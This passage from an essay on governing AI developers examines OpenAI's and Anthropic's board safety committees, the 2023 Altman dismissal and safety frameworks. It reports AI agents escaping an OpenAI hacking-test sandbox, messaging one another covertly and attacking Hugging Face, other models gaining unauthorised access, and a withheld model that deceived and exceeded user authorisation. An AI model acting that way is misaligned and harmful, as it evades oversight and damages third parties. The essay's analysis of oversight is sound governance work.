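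There is less evidence that stakeholder directors give boards early warning of problems. Employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's board, and the cheating involved many levels of the company, yet the board did not stop it for eight years. The Texas grid operator's board included market representatives, but it did not seriously discuss the storm. These directors may have known nothing, or they may have had reasons to keep quiet. Either way, giving a group a seat does not ensure that its knowledge reaches the board.

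The audit in California suggested a way to keep some of these benefits without letting sponsors decide. An AI developer could have a board with no ties to its investors or suppliers, and a separate committee where suppliers, employees, customers and members of the public comment on major releases. The committee would need to see test results early enough to respond. The board should have to answer the committee's objections in writing, because directors can easily ignore advisers who have no vote.

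## Board safety committees and what they can see and stop

Directors with full-time jobs elsewhere cannot all study hundreds of pages of test results, so a board may give the work to a safety committee, a few members who examine the dangers and report to the rest. The committee can spend more time on safety than the full board could, and its members can have more relevant knowledge. But the other directors may stop asking questions because they assume the committee has dealt with the problem.

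OpenAI and Anthropic both have a board safety committee. OpenAI's can halt the release of a model, and it has formally asked for a delay twice. Outsiders know much less about Anthropic's, which has two members.

### How a safety committee works

Managers usually see a new model before a board committee does. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group of employees from across the company who assess a model's risks and safeguards and make recommendations to the company's leaders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's committee can step in after that decision.

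This order gives managers an advantage. By the time the committee considers a model, the chief executive has taken a position and staff may have planned the launch, so a director who objects has to overturn a decision instead of helping to make it. But the order also makes sense, because a committee that helped to choose the safeguards would have trouble judging them, as the IMF's board did with its own policies.

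To judge a model, the committee can rely on managers' reports, question the employees who ran the tests, or pay outside testers to check the results. If it relies on managers' reports alone, it is unlikely to learn what managers left out.

### What hospitals show about expert directors

Hospital boards oversee dangerous work that most of their members could not do themselves. Chambers, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a framework for enhancing the performance of NHS boards*, reviewed research from 1968 to 2011 for Britain's National Health Service. Their search turned up 618 general articles about boards and 209 about health care. They found that the evidence supported having doctors on hospital boards, although the literature as a whole was fragmented and sometimes contradictory.

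Hospitals with a doctor on the board may be safer for other reasons, such as better funding. Suppose that 40 of 50 well-funded hospitals have a doctor on the board, compared with 10 of 50 poorly funded ones. Serious errors affect 2% of patients at the well-funded hospitals and 4% at the others, whoever is on the board. The average error rate would then be a third lower at hospitals with a doctor on the board (2.4%, compared with 3.6% at those without), even though the doctors made no difference.

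Researchers could separate the two explanations if a law had changed some hospitals' boards for reasons unrelated to the hospitals' performance, as the German reform of 1994 did for employee seats. Without such a test, the hospital evidence makes expert directors a sensible choice but doesn't show how much good they do. Doctors who work at the hospital they oversee may also want to protect their colleagues, as might a researcher who sits on the board of the AI developer they work for.

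Chambers and colleagues did not settle what allows a board to keep its attention on the quality of care, which is the question most relevant to safety committees. They also found no significant studies of whether training and similar help made boards more effective, apart from board members' self-reports. That is a reason not to expect too much from the annual training that the attorneys general required for OpenAI's directors.

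The review also warns that public bodies often copy private companies' committees and procedures without asking whether they suit the work. An AI developer could similarly set up a safety committee because its competitors have one. The committee would look reassuring in a prospectus even if its members never saw any test results.

### OpenAI's power to halt a release

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. By early 2025, the company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

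The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured lets the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee require measures to make a model safer, including halting its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The agreement also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the company and the Foundation. The contract's wording determines what happens if the committee fails to act. The model stays unreleased if the company needs the committee's approval before each release, but is released if the committee has to object after the chief executive has decided.

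The public cannot tell which it is. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for not publishing the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and for not explaining publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so at least one outside party can check it.

### Kolter and Christiano

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings and has a right to any other information the company's directors receive about AI safety and security. This prevents managers from briefing those directors without him, but it is less useful if managers tell the directors nothing.

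Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will also attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and worked there on a now common method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The German public banks' directors lacked comparable recent, hands-on experience in finance.

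His arrival gives the committee a second AI expert, who can confirm or challenge Kolter's reading of a test.

Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, so the committee's other members all sit on both boards. If the committee decides by majority and has at least three of these other members, they can outvote the two experts.

Christiano is unusually worried for someone helping to oversee an AI developer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. These figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He stressed that his estimates express his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He wrote that the AI industry, including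 OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Crawford and Sobel's reasoning suggests that the other directors may discount his warnings because they know his views. His approval of a model would be more informative, because he is less likely than most directors to give it lightly. His reputation could also make OpenAI look safer even if the rest of the committee ignored him. Perhaps for this reason, he wrote that he was not endorsing the company's practices by joining, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

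Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body where he evaluated models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not take part there in any model evaluation or in anything related to OpenAI. The rule protects other developers, whose confidential test results he might otherwise see. But it also means that the government loses an experienced evaluator to OpenAI's committee.

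When they announced the appointment, neither Christiano nor the Foundation mentioned whether he has a financial interest in OpenAI. A developer should publish whether each member of its safety committee has a financial interest in the company, particularly if the member is a former employee.

### What the committee has delayed

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee affects decisions is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said it had met no pushback.

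Two delays show that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But its strictness is hard to judge without knowing how many models it reviewed, how long the delays lasted and what changed as a result. Two delays in four reviews would suggest a demanding committee or very poor preparation by managers, while two in forty would not.

Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because the delays cost the company little. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, even an investor who cared only about money would have accepted precautions costing less than about $200 million. Managers' response to an expensive delay would be a better test of the committee's power.

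The informal delays may have mattered more than the formal ones. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied requested further information far more often than they rejected proposals. A request for data lets a director slow a release without accusing anyone of recklessness. But outsiders can't easily count such requests, and managers may learn to treat them as paperwork.

### Danger before a model's release

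The power to halt releases would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known accident, because it involved unreleased models. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to raise the alarm, according to Not For Private Gain's account.

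- From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be working separately exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team noticed that month but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.
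- The attack on Hugging Face followed and involved more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee's written role covers how the company develops and releases models, so it probably had the authority to ask about the tests, but that authority would have been of little use if the directors didn't know that anything had happened.

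Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which suggests that any developer's safety committee should oversee testing.

One remedy would be a list of events that staff must report to the committee within a day, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or disabling a monitoring system. The list should define events by what happened rather than by how serious they seem, because OpenAI's staff saw the message board and misjudged its importance. Some reports would be trivial, so the committee would need someone to sort through them.

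Overseeing a company's safety work is difficult for a committee of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, though it had hired people to run its grant programmes. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, and it is reasonable for the company to run most of the tests, but the committee needs someone to check the company's work.

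The California agreement already requires the company to provide the Foundation with reasonable staff and resources free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Employees lent by the company would know its systems well, but their careers would still depend on the managers whose work they were checking.

The Foundation could instead hire its own staff. It has said it plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, mostly on philanthropy. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost 2% of that. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to be what prevents the committee from having its own staff, although such specialists may be hard to recruit.

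### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust seems to have appointed both. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. The other three of the seven directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark Capital.

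Neither committee member is an Anthropic executive, which is an advantage when they question one, and neither has an obvious sponsor with a financial stake in the next release. However, neither has made a career in AI research. Narasimhan knows from the drug industry how to hold back a promising product until the evidence is good enough. But regulators decide whether Novartis can sell a new medicine, while nobody outside Anthropic has to approve a new version of its model, Claude. Narasimhan also has to run Novartis, which limits his time for the committee.

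In safety decisions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. An Anthropic director could therefore lawfully object to the cost of a delay proposed by another. However, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that the prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose.

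It is unclear who at Anthropic has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic once said its board was ultimately responsible for approving the release of new frontier models, which would be a strong power if it still applies. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. Reuters named the committee's members but did not describe any power to halt a release.

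A committee of two also has no majority when its members disagree. If each independently judges a model correctly 70% of the time, as in the earlier voting examples, they will disagree 42% of the time.

| Committee and rule | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must approve a release | 91% | 49% |
| Two members, both must agree to halt one | 49% | 91% |
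| Three members, majority decides | 78% | 78% |

If both members have to agree before the committee can halt a release, it lets through about half of the unsafe models. If both have to approve a release, the committee stops nearly all unsafe models but also blocks half of the safe ones. A third member would prevent ties. If that person were an AI expert who judged correctly 90% of the time, the committee would judge 87% of safe models and 87% of unsafe ones correctly. Anthropic could add a third member without removing any current directors.

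### The trust as an adviser on risk

Besides electing directors, the trustees of Anthropic's trust advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee. The trustees could therefore hear about a dangerous model before it is released and object to its release. But this role does not let them stop anything, and managers may be able to choose when to consult them.

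The trustees' advice is also hard to assess from outside. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) criticised the trust for operating in "near-total opacity", noting that its governing agreement was not public and that trustees served one-year terms. Short terms give trustees frequent reasons to think about reappointment, and concern about reappointment seems to have discouraged dissent among independent directors in China.

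Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given who the trustees are. The newest, Christopher Stubbs, is a physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He will be able to follow a statistical argument about test results but would still need help from people who test AI models.

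On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This major safety decision is evidence that the committee or the trust works only if one of them asked for it.

### What developers promise in writing

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will look for dangers in their models and respond to them. In principle, a board committee could use the framework to hold managers to their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the frameworks of twelve developers were specific enough for outsiders to do the same.

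Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. They scored every framework on every criterion, which made 780 scores, and gave some criteria more weight.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a developer would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

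| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, including board oversight, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

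The frameworks often lack commitments that would make a safety committee's work easier. The median score for an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by employees who are independent of the teams they examine. A committee without a risk officer or auditors has to rely more on the people who built the model. The frameworks were also often unclear about who could make or veto the final decision, so a director might read one and still not know whether the committee could stop a release.

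These scores measure documents, not conduct, and involve some subjective judgment. A developer can gain points for a promise it later breaks, or lose points for something it does well but never wrote down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates both problems. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework therefore left out the committee's place in the Foundation and the power to halt releases that appears in the California agreement.

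OpenAI also said in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. It then classified its Astra model as critical for hacking without making the update, although it had said in August that one was coming. Anyone who scored the framework in 2025 could not have foreseen this.

The documents have also changed since the assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older framework. For instance, it says the company "may" seek outside input, and it applies mainly to models that people outside OpenAI can use. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack involved models that were still internal.

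California's law may have encouraged developers to promise less, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, but managers may fear the publicity more than the fine. A committee shouldn't treat compliance with a framework as proof that a model is safe, and OpenAI's committee at least has the right to demand more.

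### How the two committees compare

The five criteria for safety oversight give OpenAI's committee a clear lead, but partly because more information about it is public.

| Criterion | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Strong: two members are AI researchers | Limited: experience in medicine and government, but no AI researcher |
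| Information that does not come only through management | Partial: two members attend the company's board meetings, but there is no public sign of dedicated staff | Unclear: the trust can advise the board, but its advice is not public |
| Time | Doubtful: members are part-time, and the time allowed for each review is not public | Doubtful: one of the two members runs Novartis |
| Power to stop | Strong on paper: it can halt a release, but the contract is not public | Unclear: outsiders do not know who has the final say |
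| Record of having changed decisions | Some: two formal delays, but the models and reasons are not public | None reported |

Outsiders know about OpenAI's committee largely because an attorney general published an agreement and Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. Anthropic's committee could have similar powers and use them often without outsiders knowing. Its low marks are therefore only weak evidence that it is ineffective, but they are a reason to ask Anthropic for more information.

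Yoshino and Lemos think an oversight body should publish its decisions and the reasons for them. They belong to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from its social networks, so they have an interest in recommending their own model. The board has issued more than 200 binding decisions. By its own count, Meta has also adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, wholly or in part. Restoring a deleted post is much easier than recalling a dangerous AI model, and publishing a test result could help someone misuse the model. But a developer could safely publish how many releases its committee reviewed each year, how many it delayed and for how long. The developer could add the reasons for a delay once it had fixed the problem.

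## Whether a board's decision holds against investors, partners and staff

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, but a legal power is of little use if the people hurt by a decision can cripple the company until the board backs down. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023. They had clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back.

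No investor or business partner had a seat on that board, so bargaining between sponsors can't explain the reversal.

### The six directors

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its directors owed their duties to the mission. Several directors had left the board in quick succession. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had been waiting for a change like this, because removal became feasible only when most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

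| Director | Position and ties | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President | Lost his seat, then left with Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist; held OpenAI shares | Supported it, then changed sides |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | Supported it and stayed on the new board |
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher; formerly associated with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy | Supported it and left |
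| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; director since 2018 | Supported it and left |

The three directors who did not work for OpenAI discussed Altman with Sutskever and asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo, by disappearing email, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He didn't tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

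This secrecy made the evidence hard to check. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not verify her accounts with the other people involved, and he couldn't recall any discussion with his fellow directors about interviewing them. He later said that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

OpenAI's lawyer also used the deposition to question Toner's ties. Holden Karnofsky, once a leader of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Sutskever remembered that an article Toner published in October 2023 had praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and at one point supported her removal. None of this shows that Toner acted for Anthropic, but a director with no sponsor can still have connections that colleagues distrust.

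### Five days in November

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Brockman as a director and made Murati interim chief executive.
- Saturday 18 November: Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever wasn't sure which side had made the first approach. The directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend, and Anthropic expressed "excitement", as Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, also reported. Sutskever opposed the idea, but the other directors were more supportive. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles.
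- Sunday 19 November: Negotiations over Altman's return stalled on the question of who would sit on the board. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and assured OpenAI's staff that there were places for them too. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter, as Parameter noted.
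- Tuesday 21 November: The board agreed to reinstate Altman.

Neither the directors nor their largest partner had prepared for this. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that OpenAI had been "amateur city" that week and that directors gave him no clear answers about their reasons. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a rival company or joining Google.

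### Who chose the new board

California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reported Altman's testimony that the outgoing directors fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. That is formally correct. The initial new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to remain.

Messages that lawyers introduced at the trial show that Microsoft also had a say in the choice of directors. While Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed candidates by text with three Microsoft executives. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, strongly opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed her because of her ties to Google, Microsoft's main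 competitor in AI. He supported Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom Altman had also suggested.

Greene did not join the board, but Desmond-Hellmann did in March 2024, when OpenAI added three directors and gave Altman back his seat (OpenAI, 2024). The messages don't prove that Microsoft decided either outcome, and Desmond-Hellmann was well qualified to run a large organisation. But Microsoft, which had no right to appoint directors, was discussing candidates with the chief executive they would supervise.

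Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the replacements for Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI has since added Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, which addresses much of her complaint, but it did so well after the crisis.

### Was safety the reason?

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors' decision resulted from a loss of trust between them and Altman, and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, but without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and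 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Former directors and executives described the dispute differently at the Musk trial in 2026. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever testified that he had told the board Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Altman told the court he disagreed with witnesses who said he had misled them.

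These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. There is no good evidence that the directors were trying to stop a particular model. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Murati's story, had gone through the safety review. But directors who can't believe the chief executive can't reliably oversee safety, whatever the lies are about. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that a board could not accept a skipped safety review even if the model turned out to be harmless.

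WilmerHale's clients had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to prefer a finding that justified it. But Sutskever saw no reason to doubt their independence, and the summary also confirmed that the old board's public statement was accurate. In any case, "did not mandate removal" is a weak defence of Altman, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss someone, and directors usually have to use their judgment.

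At trial, Musk sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

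### Why the board gave way

Altman later said that the board's power to dismiss him "didn't quite work" in practice, and called this a governance failure. The directors could dismiss him, but other people controlled what OpenAI needed to operate.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer before the crisis that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had in turn taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI and could not afford to build a second supercomputer for its own researchers. Still, Microsoft could replace OpenAI if it managed to hire the staff, while the board had no replacement for Microsoft or the staff.

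The employees also had money at stake, because they were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from the sale and considered valuing the shares at zero.

Even directors who cared only about safety could have had a reason to give in. Suppose they score a new chief executive with the staff still in place at 80 out of 100, Altman's return under a new board at 50, and the staff's move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit has any control, at 20. Holding out is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that the staff are bluffing.

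Suppose Microsoft had made no offer and the staff would have scattered among many companies. The directors might value that outcome at 40, because it would at least slow development. Holding out would then be worthwhile even if they saw only a 25% chance that the staff were bluffing. Microsoft's offer therefore weakened the board's position by making the threat more believable and the result worse if the staff carried it out.

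This may explain a remark by Toner that shocked some employees. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would contradict its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible in principle for a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. But once Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, their work would probably have continued at a company that the directors couldn't supervise.

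Dismissing a popular chief executive is an extreme test of a board's strength. A board might well win a dispute over delaying one model by three months, because the delay threatens employees' wealth far less and gives them nobody to rally around. The board would be more likely to lose if the chief executive resigned in protest and turned the delay into a fight over leadership.

### Would investor directors have helped?

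A director from an investor or from Microsoft would probably have known about the share sale and asked who would supply computing power if the partnership broke down. WilmerHale found that the board gave key stakeholders no notice and did not expect its decision to destabilise the company. A well-connected director could have prevented these failures of information.

But the same director might have prevented the decision itself. Four of six directors supported Altman's dismissal. One more opponent would have made the vote four to three, and the dismissal would still have passed. Two more would have made it four to four, and the dismissal would have failed.

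A single constituency director could therefore have warned the board without having the votes to stop it, but only if that director kept the plan secret. A Microsoft executive on the board who learned of the plan would have had a strong motive to tell Nadella, despite owing a duty to OpenAI. Sutskever feared that any leak would end the discussions. He may have been right, because Microsoft moved quickly to protect its investment once it heard.

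Investor directors don't always protect a chief executive. Those at Gabb Wireless removed its founder, and investor directors at OpenAI might have had doubts about Altman if they had seen Sutskever's memo. They could also have reassured other investors after removing him. The outcome would have depended on whether they thought Altman's conduct or his departure was the bigger danger to their money. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's backers seem to have feared his departure more.

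The board could have got most of the useful warnings without giving anyone else a seat. Its lawyers could have reviewed the Microsoft contract and the terms of the share sale. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, agreed on a permanent successor before the vote and prepared an explanation that staff would believe. But each extra conversation would have raised the risk of a leak. Any board that can act only in secret has this problem, whoever sits on it. That is a good reason to investigate a chief executive early, before dismissal is the only option.

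### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to give up their social aims under market pressure "amoral drift". Suppose a shareholder has 100 shares, and a bidder offers $10 a share more than the market price because it plans to raise profits by polluting. If the choice were hers alone, the shareholder would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution. But she has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so she feels only about 50 cents' worth of responsibility, and she sells for an extra $1,000. Other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who foresee this may choose to pollute first, so that no bidder can offer more.

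*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from the wrong groups. Both companies shielded their boards from shareholders, but they also gave shares or claims on profits to employees and computing suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as shareholders do and, unlike most shareholders, can stop the company from working by leaving.

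The crisis at OpenAI fits this argument well, but it doesn't show how much of the staff's revolt was about money. Employees may have liked Altman, followed their colleagues or distrusted a board that wouldn't explain itself. Sutskever, who held shares, signed the letter but said he had not been worried about losing them. If money was the main motive, employees with more shares should have been more likely to sign, but this is hard to test because nearly everyone signed. The chapter describes its account of the board's thinking as speculation.

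It also seems too quick to dismiss the threat from ordinary investors as "virtually nonexistent". TIME reported that venture capitalists, as well as Microsoft and the staff, pressed for Altman's return. Some venture firms had bought their stakes from employees, which gave the two groups a shared interest in the share price.

The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years. It acknowledges that this is hard to do well, because many dangers take longer than three years to appear and whoever measures safety would control people's pay. It also cites research on similar bonuses for environmental and social goals, which found that companies set the goals so that executives nearly always met them. The chapter therefore presents an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust as preferable.

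Another idea in the chapter is a bond that the company must repay only if it misses its social goals. The company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But the penalty would have to be very large to influence a leading developer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so a $1 billion bond would put about 0.1% of the company's value at risk. Putting 1% at risk would take about $8.5 billion from investors willing to lose their money if the company behaved well. The chapter notes that few such investors exist.

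### Anthropic's answer

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Dario Amodei was a little more careful and told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder".

OpenAI's directors answered to no shareholders, and three of the four who dismissed Altman did not work at the company. Anthropic had a more conventional board, with shareholders choosing some directors and the trust choosing others. The trust also receives advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. Under this arrangement, a small group of directors is less likely to surprise everyone else.

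But an arrangement that prevents surprises does not necessarily help a board's decision hold. Suppose the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei after a proper investigation, with months of notice. Anthropic's staff would still own valuable shares, and other companies would still want to hire them. Its founders know how effective a group departure can be, since all seven had worked at OpenAI before they started a competitor. Anthropic may be less vulnerable than OpenAI was in one respect, because it buys computing power from several suppliers instead of depending on one.

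Part of the 2024 defence has also weakened. TIME described a board accountable to shareholders including Google and Amazon. Anthropic's largest partners now have almost no votes, so they would have less influence before a crisis and might learn of it later.

The Harvard chapter describes another weakness, which concerns who can sue the trustees. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can, and so can shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Those shareholders would be unlikely to sue trustees for letting through a dangerous but profitable model, though they might sue if the trustees' caution had cost them money.

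Israel told TIME that the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate" to put safety ahead of profit. That flexibility doesn't help them keep staff from leaving.

### The pauses and the withheld release of 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. It was also better at finishing demanding tasks without help (Reporter.gr, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of The Wall Street Journal's report), so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value by not releasing it.

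It is unclear what part the board played in OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* both attributed the decision to the company and quoted Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Neither mentioned the board or its Safety and Security Committee, which may have demanded the decision, approved it or only heard about it.

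Managers might also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object. In that case the committee would have changed the outcome without making a decision, and a count of its formal interventions, such as the two delays Kolter described in May, would understate its influence. But the count would be the same if managers had never thought about the committee.

The boards' role in decisions to stop work inside the companies is also unclear. OpenAI temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models in September, but Israel National News does not say who ordered the halt. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability. To credit either board, an outsider would need to know whether the directors voted, what management proposed and whether the directors asked for more.

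No matter who made them, these decisions are poor evidence that a board can overrule its managers. Altman and Amodei had both called for slower development by the time OpenAI shelved the model, and OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly defended the decision. Even a weak board would have let managers be cautious, so a better test would be a halt that the chief executive opposed.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems, because customers who wanted a new model could get one. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon. A board that withheld a company's only competitive product for six months would face much more resistance from investors and staff.

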